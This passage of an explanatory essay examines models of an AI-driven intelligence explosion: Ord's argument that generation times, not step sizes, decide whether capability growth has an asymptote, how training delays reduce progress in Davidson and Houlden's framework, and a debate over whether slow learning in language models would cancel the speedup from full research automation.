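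Davidson and Houlden's main simulation also starts with a sudden jump, but their retraining variant uses the rule that suits gradual automation. These two assumptions are consistent only if earlier AI has already led the company to shorten its training runs. In that case, earlier AI has also found many of the easy improvements, which is a reason to choose a lower f. A company that automated its research unexpectedly might have more improvements left to find, but it would have to wait longer to benefit from them.

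### Bigger steps instead of faster ones

Ord thinks models of explosive growth pay too little attention to the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. For an AI company, this might be the time needed to design and train a new model, which then helps design the next.

Generation time can stay constant while doubling time shrinks. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and the four models it finishes in a year are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as good as their respective predecessors. The average doubling time falls from three months to 11 days, and the last model is about 33,000 times as good as the one the company started with. However large the steps become, the total improvement stays finite because the company completes only a finite number of them.

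A graph of AI capability can therefore have a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability exceeds every finite level, only if the company completes infinitely many loops before that date. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. Each new generation of chips doubles the researchers' speed and so halves the time they need for the next. If the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

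The size of each improvement matters much less than the generation times in determining whether there is an asymptote. Even a fixed improvement at each step produces one if the generation times add up to a finite total, but no improvement is large enough to produce one if those times never fall below some minimum above zero.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. This problem doesn't show up in many models of an explosion because they use continuous equations, in which every gain feeds back immediately. Ord's result doesn't contradict Davidson and Houlden's forecast, because they assume an effective limit and never predict infinite software. But it challenges the assumption in their retraining variant that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

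With a fixed generation time, a larger f makes each new model a bigger improvement on the last. This example uses Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other inputs and assumes that the research workforce stays the same until a new model arrives after three months. Software then doubles about 5 times in that period with an f of 8, and about 11 times with an f of 32. Quadrupling the research pace gives roughly twice as many doublings because ideas get harder to find and the AI looking for them has not improved.

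Under the same assumptions, a fixed delay could cut the first year's progress by more than half. With an f of 8 and no delay, the company makes 4.4 years of AI progress in that year. If a new model arrives every three months and includes every improvement found by then, the company makes a little under 3 years of progress. If each model includes only the improvements known when its three-month training run began, the company makes a little under 2. In these figures, 8 is the speed of research alone. If f already allows for training time, as Davidson and Houlden say, the figures count part of the delay twice. They also leave out all the improvements that need no new model, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

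Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress first speeds up while AI shortens the time between generations from human to machine timescales. Once that time stops falling, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate if each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. If the improvements kept getting bigger, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would have no asymptote. Finally, progress slows as the AI approaches the limits of what is possible.

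The process could be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord notes that if AI progress became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, a decade of progress would happen every year. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### If AI learns only when a new model is trained

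A reader of Greenblatt's post on full automation without an explosion thought that models' slow learning might eliminate the speedup. Human researchers learn as they work, so an idea someone masters this month can lead to another next month. Today's language models acquire deep skills mainly through training. A model can reason about a new discovery, but in the reader's view only its successor can fully absorb it.

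The reader estimated that such a model might think about 200 times as fast as a person. It would finish routine research quickly, because it would already have the skills. Harder research often requires a long series of discoveries, each depending on a deep understanding of the one before. If the AI has to wait weeks or months for a new model at every step, it could be slower than people at this work, even if it did all of the company's research. The reader thought it somewhat likely that full automation reached by scaling up current methods would bring no speedup.

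Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that could automate perhaps 98% of AI research, since it would still be poor at finding fundamentally new methods. He also doubted that this could last, because AI that had pushed current methods to their limits would probably be capable enough to find better ones. Automating all the work on current methods would also require at least some ability to make significant advances. The reader insisted that the AI would do 100% of the research and that only its slow learning would hold it back.

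This disagreement is partly about what counts as full automation. An AI that can't build on its own discoveries as well as a person is less capable than the researcher it replaces, so it falls short of Davidson and Houlden's definition. Under that definition, the objection is a reason to expect full automation later rather than to lower f. The objection still matters to anyone trying to recognise the starting point, because a company could stop needing human researchers before its AI met the definition.

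The reader didn't expect slow learning to last forever, and gave a 50% chance that AI able to learn faster than human researchers would set off an intelligence explosion by 2032 or 2033. If nobody found a better way for AI to learn, robots might eventually build enough chips to make training a thousand times as fast, which the reader expected to happen between 2044 and 2050.

A company could test for this problem before it automated all its research. It could give people and AI agents the same unfamiliar research problem for several months, without retraining the agents' model. If the people kept improving while the agents levelled off, the agents' speed on short tasks would be a poor guide to f.
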